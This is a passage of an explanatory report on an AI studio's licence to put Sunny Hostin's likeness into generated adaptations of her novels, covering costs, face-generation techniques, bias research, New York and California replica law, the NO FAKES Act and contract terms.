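PetaPixel objects that $2,000 is nowhere near the real cost if you include energy and the development of the models. The budget already covers part of this, because model companies have to recover their electricity bills from customers, at least in the long run, but it leaves out environmental damage. In 2025, MIT Technology Review compared the energy needed to generate five seconds of video to running a microwave for more than an hour. By that measure, "Dreams of Violets" took the equivalent of some 4,000 microwave hours at an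 r of 4.4, and 57,000 at an r of 63. The comparison may not fit Kling, but it shows that discarded clips account for most of the energy as well as most of the money.

### Would a summer drama be as cheap?

With a video model, a sea monster normally costs no more to produce than two women talking on a porch, but with a camera crew it costs more. AI therefore saves the most on films that need expensive effects. *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* predicts that executives will find AI hardest to resist in action and science fiction, and that it will play a much smaller role in films such as the drama "Tár". Films of Hostin's novels, like "Tár", would need few expensive effects.

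They also lack the practical reason Koosha gave for generating "Dreams of Violets", which was that a crew filming that story in Tehran would have risked arrest. Bad weather and high rents could make filming on Martha's Vineyard harder, but a crew there would not risk arrest.

AI would still save money, because it also replaces the crew, cameras, locations and cast. Generating a 100-minute adaptation of "Summer on the Bluffs" at ten cents a second would cost about $38,000 with an r of 63 and $96,000 with an r of 160. At 28 cents a second and an r of 160, it would cost about $270,000. Wages and rights would be extra. The highest figure is well below the $2 million that Rogers gave for an independent film, but more than a hundred times what Fountain 0 says it spent on "Dreams of Violets".

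For a drama, r could be higher or lower than for an action film. Conversations can run in longer shots than fights, so the editor would trim less from each clip. But a quiet scene gives the viewer little to look at except faces and gestures, which is where the reporter who reviewed "Hell Grind" thought it failed. The hero held a slice of pizza as if he had never seen one, and during a tender flashback the characters started to laugh in eerie unison. A beach read is largely people eating, laughing and remembering, so a careful director would have to reject many clips that might pass in a battle. Viewers who see Hostin on television every weekday would also notice small errors in her face that they would miss in a stranger's.

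Cheap revision would help a drama as much as a fantasy. Hostin could watch a cut, decide that a friendship ends too early and ask for new scenes without reassembling a cast. Fountain 0 could also make a film set in summer during the winter.

Generating footage with AI doesn't reduce what a studio pays for a story or a famous face. Fountain 0 paid nothing to use Homer's story, but Hostin can charge for three novels as well as her likeness. If the footage costs less than $100,000, her fees could easily be the largest item in the budget. Before "Odysseus" came out, Ash Koosha told Rotten Tomatoes that the people lending their faces and voices to the film would receive a share of its profits, an arrangement that keeps the initial payments small. If Hostin has accepted similar terms, her income from the films depends on whether they make a profit.

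## How is a real person's face put into generated video?

A video generation model normally produces a person's face along with the rest of the shot, using pictures of that person as a guide. If Fountain 0 uses Hostin's likeness, it will probably do this rather than paste her face onto footage of another woman. The studio has not published its method for the real people who appear in "Odysseus: The Fall". But it uses Kuaishou's Kling model, and Kuaishou's published technical reports and research papers give a good idea of what a studio could do with a few photographs of Hostin.

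### From noise to a clip

A five-second clip at 832 by 480 pixels and 16 frames a second contains nearly 100 million colour values. Generating them directly would take too much computing, so an encoder first compresses video into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent. The model works on latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into video.

Many current models learn by a method known as flow matching. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vera*, describe a common version, rectified flow. Several of them work at Kuaishou, and four also contributed to Kling. Training begins with the latent of a real clip, z₁, and an array of random numbers of the same size, z₀, which is the noise. The software mixes them:

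zₜ = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀

Here t is a number between 0 and 1. As t rises, the mixture zₜ moves from pure noise to the real clip at a constant rate, z₁ − z₀, known as the velocity. The model has to predict the velocity when given only the mixture, t and some guidance. Training tries to make its average error as small as possible:

L = E[‖v(zₜ, t, y) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²]

L is the error, v is the model's prediction, and y is the guidance, such as a text prompt and reference images. The double bars and the exponent mean the sum of the squared errors across the array. E means the average over many clips, noise arrays and values of t. Training lowers L by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

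Suppose a latent were a single number, with a real value of 5 and a noise value of 1. Halfway between them, the mixture is 3 and the velocity is 4. A model that predicted a velocity of 3 would have a squared error of 1.

To generate a new clip, the software starts with noise alone. The model predicts a velocity, the software moves the noise a short way in that direction, and the process repeats until t reaches 1. If the prediction were always right, one step would be enough. For example, starting from 3, half of a velocity of 4 leads straight to 5. But many different clips could fit the same noise and prompt, so the early predictions are a blurred average of them and the software has to adjust the direction as it goes. Different starting noise gives a different clip, so a director can ask for the same shot twice and get two different results.

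Older diffusion models use the same idea but usually learn to predict the noise instead of the velocity. The *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes Kling's generator as a diffusion transformer but doesn't give its exact formula. Originally, each clip took 150 runs of the model. Kuaishou cut this to 10 by training a faster version to reproduce the slower one's results.

### Reference images

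Many women would fit a prompt that describes Hostin's hair, age and complexion, whereas reference images specify her particular face.

Kling accepts several pictures of the same person from different angles and with different expressions and lighting. A user can also upload a three- to eight-second video of the person, according to Kling AI's *Everything You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni* (2026). Kling 4.0 takes up to 15 references for one clip, including up to ten images and seven separate subjects, according to etnet's Hong Kong news report *【ＡＩ】快手可靈新一代視頻生成模型Kling 4.0上線，單次可生成最長30秒視頻*.

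The model's weights stay the same. The software divides the photographs and the unfinished clip into small blocks of numbers, or tokens. At each layer of the model, a calculation known as attention updates every video token with a weighted average of information from the other tokens. Xu and colleagues split the result for the video tokens into two parts:

O = A₁V₁ + A₂V₂

V₁ is the information in the video tokens, and V₂ is the information in the reference tokens. A₁ and A₂ are the weights that the video tokens give to the video and reference tokens respectively, and all the weights for any one video token add up to 1. The term A₂V₂ carries the person's face into the clip. If a video token near the left eye gives the photographs a total weight of 0.3, the photographs supply 30% of that token's average at that layer.

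Reference photographs can influence the generated video too much. *BindWeave* (2025) shows rival models reproducing a reference picture of a cat almost unchanged, so that it barely moves. A model can learn to do this if its reference pictures in training come from the same clip that it has to reconstruct, because copying the pose and background then reduces the error. Xu and colleagues instead matched people across different clips from the same source video, dropped pairs that were too alike, and built about a million examples. In Hostin's films, publicity photographs of her smiling at the camera could produce a heroine who keeps doing so.

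A studio that uses reference images doesn't have to train the model on each new person, so it can begin as soon as it has the pictures. Each extra image slows generation, however, because the model has more to process. Kuaishou reports that long reference inputs slow its Kling model significantly, and that storing and reusing some of the calculations made it about twice as fast.

### Fine-tuning

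The other way is to train the model further on pictures of one person, which is known as fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues cite DreamBooth, a 2023 method for image models, as an example. Retraining every weight is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's original tables of weights, and B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has only 16 columns and A has only 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many.

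The model is trained on pictures or clips of the person, usually labelled with an invented name. Training uses the same objective as before but changes only B and A. The result is a small file, and anyone who loads it into the same model can generate the person by using the invented name in a prompt. If such a file were made for Hostin, it could be moved elsewhere and used to produce her face, so her licence ought to settle who may keep it.

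Most of the expense of fine-tuning comes before the first clip. Somebody has to collect good pictures and rent computing for a training run, then train again for each new person and each new version of the model. Generation need not be slower, because the software can add the trained update BA to the model's original weights W beforehand. If there are too few pictures, the model may learn the person's clothes or background along with the face.

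### What Fountain 0 probably does

Fountain 0 most likely uses reference images. Its reported tools, Nano Banana for stills and Kling for video, both accept them. Customers can't download either model's weights, so fine-tuning would need a service from Google or Kuaishou, or a separate open model. This is an inference from the tools, and the studio's own software could do something else, such as correct faces after Kling generates them.

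The studio probably makes a still of Hostin in a scene and then has Kling animate it, but she may not look the same in every shot. *EM-Vid* (2026) tested a version in which an image model made each shot's first frame from the previous shot's first frame, and the characters' appearance still changed. Making every still from the original photographs should prevent errors from building up in this way, though any single image could still be wrong.

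Hostin's films may also use a newer model than the studio's first two films did. Kuaishou presented Kling 4.0 on 28 September 2026, according to Exame's *IA do Kwai avança contra o TikTok e lança gerador de vídeo* (2026), although Higgsfield had listed it in August. The general release came in October, after "Odysseus" was out. Kling 4.0 raises the maximum clip length from 15 seconds to 30, which is enough for a short conversation without a cut.

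### How researchers score a resemblance

To measure whether a generated face looks like the right person, researchers use a face-recognition network. It turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers (typically 512) that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

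For example, three faces could have vectors of only three numbers, a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and c = (0, 0.8, 0.6). Each vector has length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. For a and b, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. For a and c, it is 0 + 0.64 + 0 = 0.64. Face b is therefore a much better match for a than c is.

Xu and colleagues tested their own system, Vera, and five rival models on 100 people. They used two prompts per person and three noise arrays per prompt, which gave 600 videos per model. They scored the videos with two face-recognition networks, ArcFace and CurricularFace. In the table, B stands for billions of weights.

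| Model | ArcFace score | CurricularFace score |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.571 | 0.529 |
| VACE-14B | 0.531 | 0.507 |
| BindWeave | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.495 | 0.472 |
| Phantom-1.3B | 0.488 | 0.461 |
| VACE-1.3B | 0.487 | 0.468 |

Two strangers usually score near zero on these networks, while two real photographs of one person can score well below 1 because the pose or lighting differs, so a score of 0.571 does not mean that a face is 57% right. A fairer standard for Hostin's replica would be the score that real footage of her gets against the same photographs. Part of Vera's lead came from counting errors in the face more heavily during training, since a face fills only a small part of most frames. Without that change, its ArcFace score fell to 0.523.

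Scoring rules also affect the averages. In *LumosX* (2026), a clip scores zero if the software can't find the person. *Agentic LongLive* (2026) warns that comparing faces across shots gives high scores to videos that repeat nearly the same frame. A film in which Hostin never turned her head would therefore score well on this measure.

None of these numbers are for the current versions of Kling. Kuaishou's report on Kling-Omni gives no face-similarity scores. Kuaishou designed and ran a blind comparison with Google's Veo 3.1, using a benchmark of more than 500 cases, and evaluators preferred Kling's clips overall and for keeping a person's identity. Kling AI's claim that version 3.0 keeps characters "visually identical" across shots is advertising, and Fountain 0 evidently needed extra software to keep characters consistent.

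### Why a feature film exposes identity drift

Identity drift is unwanted change in a character's face or body, within a shot or between shots. It is easy to miss when comparing neighbouring clips. Suppose a character's face vector turns five degrees from each clip to the next, always in the same direction. Any two neighbouring clips score 0.996, which looks almost perfect. After ten steps the face vector has turned 50 degrees, and its score against the original is 0.64, the same as for a and c above.

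Long videos are prone to this because a model can process only a limited stretch at once. *SlotMem* (2026) explains that software usually generates a long video in chunks, each with access to only some of the recent footage. If a character leaves the story and returns much later, the information needed to reproduce her face may be gone. In tests for *Memento* (2026), one earlier system kept a character's identity in the first shots but gradually lost it. Another kept faces reasonably consistent within scenes but changed them from one scene to the next.

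*VideoMemory* (2026) shows characters whose facial structure, apparent age and even ethnicity change from one shot to the next. Storing and reusing information about each character reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, raising the system's consistency score from 0.51 to 0.65.

Drift has many more chances to appear in a feature film. Shots in the first part of "Hell Grind" average six seconds, and at that length a 100-minute film would have 1,000 shots. Suppose that Hostin appears in half of them and that her face has a 1% chance of being visibly wrong in each. A trailer with five shots of her would have a 95% chance of containing no mistakes, but the chance for the whole film would be under 1%. A careful director would find and replace bad shots, so some drift would add to the cost of rejected clips instead of appearing on screen.

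Scenes with several people are harder still. Xu and colleagues found that other models sometimes blended faces or gave one person's features to another, in scenes such as a birthday party and a wedding. "Summer on the Bluffs" has four central women who would often share a scene, so Fountain 0 would have to keep each woman's face consistent and distinct from the others.

### Who does the acting?

Hostin's likeness determines only how her character looks. Someone still has to decide when the character hesitates, whether she believes what she hears and how she says a line, or leave those choices to the model.

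The easiest option is to describe the scene in a prompt. Eekjun Yang, who is directing the Korean AI feature "Raphael", said in a press release for Kling that directors can describe a situation and Kling will produce a suitable emotional expression (GlobeNewswire, *Global Filmmakers Are Leveraging Kling AI to Push the Boundaries of Storytelling*, 2026). A suitable expression may also be a conventional one. If a woman hears that her godmother is giving the house to someone else, a model can easily show her looking sad. If a novelist wanted her to look relieved, the director would have to ask for that.

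A recorded voice gives more control. The *KlingAvatar 2.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that animates a person from a picture, a recording and a text prompt. Its developers tested it on 100 recordings each of English speech, Chinese speech and singing, and people judged how well the lips, face and body matched the recordings. With such a system, a voice actor's pauses and emphasis would set much of the timing of Hostin's facial movements.

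Someone can also act out the scene on camera. Kling 4.0 accepts video as a guide to a character's performance and movement, according to etnet, so another woman could play the part and Hostin's replica would copy her gestures. Hostin could also film herself, which would make the performance her own even if she never visited a set.

Kling 3.0 Omni can copy a person's voice from the same short video it uses to copy their appearance. Nobody has reported that Hostin licensed her voice, so if Fountain 0 uploaded a clip of her talking on "The View", it would have to make sure that Kling copied only her face.

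### Skin tone, hair and race

The main characters of Hostin's novels are women of colour, so it would be a serious failure if the software lightened their skin or replaced them with white women. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of research on bias, treats these as separate problems. It distinguishes fidelity bias, where a model is less accurate for some groups than for others, from representation bias, where it generates some groups too often or too rarely. Fidelity bias matters most for a replica of Hostin, while representation bias matters for any characters that Fountain 0 invents.

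*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of fidelity. The test used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Three image editors altered every portrait according to 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a senior executive or a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned race or skin colour. Two AI models then scored the 5,040 resulting pictures for unwanted changes.

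The editors lightened the skin in 72–75% of the pictures made from Black and Indian portraits, 54% of those from East Asian portraits and 44% of those from white portraits. They changed the apparent race in 14% of the Indian portraits but only 1% of the white ones. Fountain 0 would be using a similar process if it turned a photograph of Hostin into stills of her on a beach or at a dinner party. If a still made her skin too light, a video generated from it would start with that error.

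These percentages probably exaggerate what an audience would notice. Human raters scored 500 of the pictures on the same five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone. Their averages for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI models for the same pictures. People saw only about a third as much lightening, though their scores also differed significantly between racial groups. Each group had only 12 source portraits, and the test did not include Nano Banana or Kling.

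Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin, hair and features to each instruction. In the editor that changed race the most, this reduced the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.08 for Latino portraits and 0.06 for white ones. These reductions look too large, because they average 0.87 points across the seven groups, while the editor's average score was only 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1 and so could not have fallen by more than 0.62. A detailed description probably helps, but these figures don't reliably show how much. Adding the description also made the editor slightly worse at carrying out the requested change.

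The choice of model affects the race and skin tone of invented characters. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared the people in generated images with US demographic data. Of the models tested, Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most and produced lighter, less varied skin tones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from the census overall but produced the widest range of skin tones.

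Image models do not always produce the skin tone specified in a prompt. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested models with 200 pictures for each requested tone and found that an older one, SDXL, performed poorly on dark skin. Another, FLUX.1-dev, tended to make skin darker when the prompt mentioned braids, even if it also specified pale skin. This suggests that changing a character's hairstyle between scenes could also change her complexion. The test does not show how accurately the models draw braids, curls or coils, and there is much less evidence on hair texture than on skin.

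There is also less research on video than on still images (*FAIRT2V*, 2026). In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun and Saxon (2026) measured how strongly OpenAI's Sora associated 17 occupations and seven awards with race and gender. The racial associations of the occupations closely followed the real share of white workers in them, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. Kling is a different model, but if it has a similar tendency, a prompt that described the godmother in "Summer on the Bluffs" only as a retired Wall Street trader could easily produce a white character. Prompts written to counteract the bias weakened Sora's associations, so Fountain 0 should at least state each character's race and appearance in every prompt.

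Checking the result is hard because a warm sunset or a colour adjustment can change how a person's skin looks on screen. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes this problem in automatic skin-tone measurement, and notes that face-recognition systems are less accurate for some groups than for others. A similarity score could therefore be less reliable for Hostin than for a white man. Fountain 0 could compare its shots with real footage of her in similar light, and ask her whether the woman on screen looks like her.

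## What must a likeness licence settle, and what does the law require?

Hostin cannot insist on checking her replica before audiences see it unless her contract gives her that right. New York law requires companies to get a person's written consent before using her face for certain purposes. It leaves almost everything else to the contract, including how long a company may use the face and what it does with the files afterwards.

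Fountain 0 was working on likeness licences before the news about Hostin. In the July 2026 press release for "Odysseus: The Fall", Ash Koosha said the studio was developing "the kind of license agreements that we believe will become commonplace" for putting real people in films. He also said that letting people offer their likenesses while protecting their "commercial and privacy rights" would be critical to the studio's future work. Fountain 0 does not appear to have published any of these agreements.

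The release names three people whose likenesses appear in the film: Ash Koosha as Odysseus, Pooya Koosha as Eurylochus and Tom Rogers as Mentor. All three run the studio, so they can ask for a scene to be redone if they dislike how they look. Hostin is an outsider and would have to rely on what she signed.

### When the law requires consent

Hostin is a New Yorker, so New York law probably applies unless the contract chooses another state's. Section 50 of the state's Civil Rights Law makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without first getting written consent (FindLaw, *Civil Rights Law*, 2026). Section 51 lets the person sue to stop the use and recover damages. If the company knowingly broke the rule, a jury can add exemplary damages as punishment (Public.Law, *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 51*).

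The law requires written consent, so nothing Hostin said on television would count. It also lists likeness and voice separately. If she has licensed only her image, Fountain 0 should get a second written consent before cloning her voice.

The law is less clear on whether a fictional film needs consent at all. New York courts have often treated novels, plays and films as protected expression, not as "trade", even when sold for profit. But many of those disputes were about stories based on real people, and a court might be stricter about a lifelike copy of Hostin playing an invented character. With a written licence, Fountain 0 does not have to argue that consent was unnecessary.

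An exception in Section 51 lets a company use an author's name or likeness in connection with literary works that she has sold with her name or likeness attached. A bookshop can therefore display Hostin's photograph beside her novels, and Fountain 0 could perhaps rely on the same exception to advertise a film as based on her book. The exception probably would not cover a replica of Hostin playing the heroine, because the film is the studio's work and she did not sell her novels with such a replica.

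These sections require Hostin's consent but not her employer's. Neither Mediaite nor The Blaze mentions whether ABC approved the deal. Television presenters' contracts often restrict outside work, so hers may have required the network's permission. She discussed the licence on an ABC programme, which suggests that the network had no strong objection. If Fountain 0 wanted to use footage of "The View" as reference material, it might also need permission from the network or its parent company, one of which presumably owns the copyright. It would be simpler to photograph Hostin for the purpose.

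### The rules on replica contracts

New York and California also regulate contracts that let a digital replica replace a person's work. New York's rule is section 5-302 of the General Obligations Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025). California's rule began as bill AB 2602, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927* gives the enacted text.

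Both rules apply to agreements "for the performance of personal or professional services". They strike out a replica clause only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It has no reasonably specific description of how the company intends to use the replica. A clause without one can still survive if the uses fit the rest of the contract and the fundamental character of what the person recorded.
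- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with clear terms in a signed document, nor a union whose agreement covers replicas.

New York's wording of the last condition is unclear. A court could read it as requiring only a lawyer or clear signed terms, whereas California requires both. In both states, the rest of the contract remains in force even if the replica clause is unenforceable.

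California's lawmakers weakened their rule before passing it. The original bill, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, also covered clauses that let a company train generative AI on a person's voice and likeness. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version under which a contract had to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses". The enacted rule doesn't mention training and accepts a reasonably specific description of the uses.

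Hostin's licence probably falls outside both rules, because neither permission to use a face nor the sale of film rights is a service. The contract might count as a services agreement if she also promised to promote the films, record dialogue or act out scenes for her replica to copy. The enacted text of the California rule does not limit it to agreements "solely" for services, although a law firm's summary, Fenwick's *California's New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness*, describes it that way. Such a limit would exclude a contract that also dealt with book rights.

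The condition about replaced work is also hard to meet. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, California was responding to actors' concerns that replicas would do work they would otherwise have done in person. Hostin is not an actor. If a producer had filmed "Summer on the Bluffs" with cameras, she might have had a cameo, as she did in "Girls Trip", but a professional actor would almost certainly have played the lead.

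Hostin would have a better argument about scenes where she appears as herself, perhaps introducing the story, because talking to an audience is her job. Fountain 0 could reply that it never films anyone, so nobody would "otherwise" have performed. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, because it would exempt the companies that depend most on replicas.

Even if the rules applied, Hostin would have to show both that the clause was vague and that she lacked proper representation. A licence to appear in adaptations of three named novels is fairly specific. She presumably had a lawyer. She is also a lawyer herself, but it is unclear whether someone who negotiates her own contract has "legal counsel" under these rules.

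People who sign up to lend their faces for $15 need this protection much more, because they are unlikely to have a lawyer and the terms may be vague. But rules written for actors could fail to cover them, even though they have the least bargaining power. They may be licensing a face without agreeing to perform any service, and if they have never acted, the replica doesn't replace work they would have done.

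New York's definition of a replica creates another gap. It covers a simulation only if an ordinary person could not readily tell it from the real thing, whereas California's requires the simulation to be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person portrayed. A slightly stiff, obviously computer-generated version of Hostin might meet California's definition but not New York's, even though it could embarrass her more than a convincing one.

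### The federal bill

The NO FAKES Act would set minimum terms for likeness licences throughout the United States, but it has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Raw Story, 2026), which cites Politico. In committee, Cruz had raised the need to protect political satire.

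The House has a companion bill, but the committee there had not acted on it as of June (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but that may not change the bill's chances much, since it has sponsors from both parties.

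The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every person the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A living person could license this right but not sell it. The licence would need the person's own signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and it could last no more than ten years. Licences under a union agreement that covers replicas would be exempt from these requirements.

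The bill's terms would fit a licence like Hostin's because, unlike the state contract rules, they do not depend on whether the person is providing services or would otherwise have performed. The bill would also remove most of the doubt about fictional films. It covers replicas in audiovisual works, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and parody, and an adaptation of a beach read does not fall under any of these. A studio that knowingly released an unauthorised replica would owe either $25,000 per film or the person's actual losses plus the studio's profits from the replica, whichever was greater.

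The National Association of Broadcasters supports the NO FAKES Act as a safeguard for on-air personalities, according to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026). The bill would let a record company sue over a replica of a musician under exclusive contract to it, but would not give a television network the same right over a host. ABC therefore could not sue over a replica of Hostin merely because it employs her.

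The bill would do little for Hostin's existing contract, because it would impose liability for conduct covered by a licence only if the parties signed the licence after the act became law. She could still rely on sections 50 and 51 because, as Donaldson notes, the bill would preserve state laws that existed on 2 January 2025.

### What the studio may do with her face

The parties could disagree about whether a licence for "adaptations of the Summer novels" covers sequels, games, trailers and clips for social media. Hostin's contract should name the films and list any other uses separately. It should also specify whether she appears as a character or as herself, because she gives legal opinions on television and viewers could mistake a scripted opinion from her replica for her own.

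A novelist who is happy to write a love scene may not want to appear in one, and the studio can generate it without her being there to refuse. Because Hostin wrote the books, Fountain 0 could argue that she has no grounds to object to anything in them. The licence should therefore list the scenes that need her separate consent, such as those involving nudity or the endorsement of a product, and should also cover scenes that the studio adds to the story.

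The Blaze reports that Hostin controls where her image appears, but doesn't specify when she can object. The script alone won't show her what her replica looks like, and if she first sees it in the finished film, refusing will be expensive and the studio will press her to accept it. She could approve still pictures of her character first and the edited scenes later, with a deadline for each reply and a rule for what happens if she misses it.

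Fountain 0 would probably resist giving Hostin a veto over the whole film, since she could then prevent its release. A right to have her face replaced would be easier to accept. Suppose she appears in half of a 100-minute film. If the studio again generated 63 seconds for every second it kept, at ten cents a second, it could remake those 50 minutes with another face for about $19,000, plus labour.

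Hostin could also object as a novelist if a film copied her face perfectly but ruined her plot. The contract should keep her approval of the replica separate from her approval of the story.

The licence needs a separate clause on the use of her name. "Based on the novel by Sunny Hostin" is an ordinary credit, but "starring Sunny Hostin" could mislead people if she never performed. If the licence excludes her voice, it should also prohibit imitations, because the studio could otherwise hire a soundalike and get much of what she withheld.

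### Time, exclusivity and money

The licence needs one time limit for making new footage of Hostin and another for showing finished films. A streaming service will pay less for a film that it must withdraw when her licence expires. But if the studio can generate new scenes for as long as it can show the old ones, she effectively loses control of how her likeness is used. Under the NO FAKES Act, a licence would end after ten years at most, but the studio could keep using replicas in finished works on the terms originally agreed.

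After her years with Amazon, Hostin has good reason to want a production deadline as well. If Fountain 0 has not finished a film by an agreed date, the rights to her books and her face should return to her together. If only one returned, Fountain 0 could either keep a licence to her face while another producer filmed "Summer on the Bluffs" or film her novels without her.

An exclusive licence would stop Hostin from letting other companies use her likeness. Fountain 0 has some reason to ask for this, because a rival film with the same replica could make its film less distinctive. But a badly written clause could prevent her from appearing in an Amazon series based on her book, or interfere with her work for ABC. It would be safer to limit exclusivity to AI-generated adaptations of the "Summer" novels and end it if production stops.

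California's replica rule expressly does not affect exclusivity clauses, even when the replica clause in the same contract is unenforceable, so it would not protect Hostin from a broad one. A performer whose replica clause is too vague to enforce could still be barred from licensing the same replica to anyone else.

The studio does not have to use Hostin's likeness, so she needs some money on signing. The contract should also price the novels and the likeness separately, because a single fee would make it hard to work out what the studio owed if it used only one.

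A contract that promises a share of the proceeds should define "proceeds", because the value of the share depends on whether the word means revenue or profit. Fountain 0 set a rental price of $9.99 for each of its first two films. At that price, 50,000 rentals would bring in about $500,000, and 5% of revenue would give Hostin about $25,000. If she were owed 5% of profit instead, she would get nothing if the studio charged $500,000 of salaries, software and publicity to the film. Her share should include any fee a streaming service pays for the film, as well as rental income.

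### The files, a sale of the studio, and death

Fountain 0 needs photographs of Hostin, and perhaps recordings, to make a replica. Fine-tuning a model on them would also produce a file that can reproduce her face. The licence should allow training only for the agreed films and cover the outside companies that receive her pictures. Google and Kuaishou, which reportedly supply the studio's tools, are not bound by a contract between Hostin and Fountain 0, so the studio would have to check that their terms of service let it keep its promises about her data.

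Fountain 0 can delete photographs and a fine-tuned file, and confirm in writing that it has done so. If a company has used Hostin's pictures to train a general model, removing what that model learned is much harder, so the contract has to forbid such training. Fountain 0 may want to keep some files to repair a finished film later. Hostin could hold these herself and lend them back for each repair.

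Fountain 0 is a young company, so the contract should anticipate its sale or failure. Section 51 allows a company to sell or transfer material containing a person's likeness for lawful uses, although a buyer would still need Hostin's consent where the law requires it. Her licence should forbid any transfer of the licence or of files containing her likeness without her agreement. It should also count a takeover of Fountain 0 as a transfer, because a buyer could otherwise obtain the licence by acquiring the company.

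Meredith Rose of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told S&P Global that under the NO FAKES Act, a competitor could buy an app to get the likeness rights it held, and people could lose such rights in a bankruptcy. The committee's version addresses part of her objection by barring the transfer of a living person's right through bankruptcy or debt collection. This would protect Hostin if she went bankrupt, but it is less clear that it would help her if Fountain 0 went bankrupt and someone bought its licences.

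The licence should also state whether the studio may make new films with her replica after her death. New York protects a deceased person's likeness for 40 years, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. The federal bill would protect it for ten years at first, with five-year renewals up to a maximum of 70 years. To renew, her heirs would have to show that her likeness had recently been used with authorisation, and the continued sale of a film in which she was recognisable would count. An adaptation made now could therefore help her heirs keep control of her likeness for decades.

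Novelists can leave their books to one person and the rights in their likeness to another. If Hostin did this, Fountain 0 might need both heirs to agree to a new film. She could avoid a dispute by naming one person to decide, or by ruling out new performances after her death.

Finally, the contract should list the reasons either side can end it early. Hostin argues about politics on television, and the studio may want to end the contract if a controversy makes her likeness hard to market. She may want the same right if one of the studio's other films embarrasses her. If the licence ends during production, the simplest rule is that the studio can finish the film but must replace her face.

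### How other people have licensed themselves

None of the well-known people in the table has a published contract, and in some cases even the reported facts are thin.

| Arrangement | Who consented | What they licensed | Did the person perform? | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny Hostin, "Summer" adaptations | Hostin | Her image; reports differ on her name | No performance reported | Undisclosed |
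| Michael Caine, audiobook of "The Odyssey" | Caine | His voice | Not reported | Not reported |
| Val Kilmer, "As Deep as the Grave" | His family | His likeness | No performance reported; he died in 2025 | Not reported |
| Grimes, "Gods Don't Give Gifts" | Not reported | Not reported; her face is recognisable | Not reported | Not reported |
| CAA Vault | Each client | Image, likeness and voice, for uses the client chooses | Yes, for the scan | No figures published |
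| Public face sign-ups | Each person who signs up | Their face, mainly for Chinese microdramas | No performance reported | $15 to $700 |

A recognisable face in an AI-generated film does not show whether that person also performed the voice. TheWrap reports that viewers can easily recognise the musician Grimes in "Gods Don't Give Gifts", an AI-generated science fiction anthology due in US cinemas on 4 December 2026. It also reports that a dozen voice actors worked on the film, but not whether Grimes was one of them.

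Caine and Hostin could make their own decisions, whereas Kilmer's family had to decide for him. The family may know what he would have wanted, but he cannot watch a scene and reject it, as Hostin can if her contract lets her.

The Vault, run by the talent agency CAA, gives clients more control over the files. *Rare look at how Hollywood is already harnessing AI* (Smith, 2025) describes a session of about three hours in which the agency records a client's movements, expressions and voice, after which the client owns the replica. Alexandra Shannon, CAA's head of strategic development, argued that owning a replica strengthens a client's case against anyone who makes an unauthorised one, and said that clients would not license theirs at a discount. CAA represents the people it scans, so it has an interest in keeping the price of their replicas high.

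The size of the market is unclear. Tammy Brandt, CAA's deputy general counsel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *As Hollywood leans into AI, the real battle is over likeness* that she was seeing more deals involving digital likenesses, but that Hollywood had been slow to work out how to make money from them. The only published prices in the table are for people who signed up to lend their faces, mainly to microdramas. Hostin and Fountain 0 would therefore have had few public deals to guide them in pricing her likeness.

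## Does the deal take work from actors?

A likeness licence pays the person whose face a studio uses, but not the actors who would have played the parts in a live-action version. When Hostin defended the Fountain 0 deal on "The View" on 11 September 2026, her co-hosts objected that it would take work from Black and Brown actors. She replied that those actors were losing nothing, because the studios would not make her films anyway.

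### The argument on "The View"

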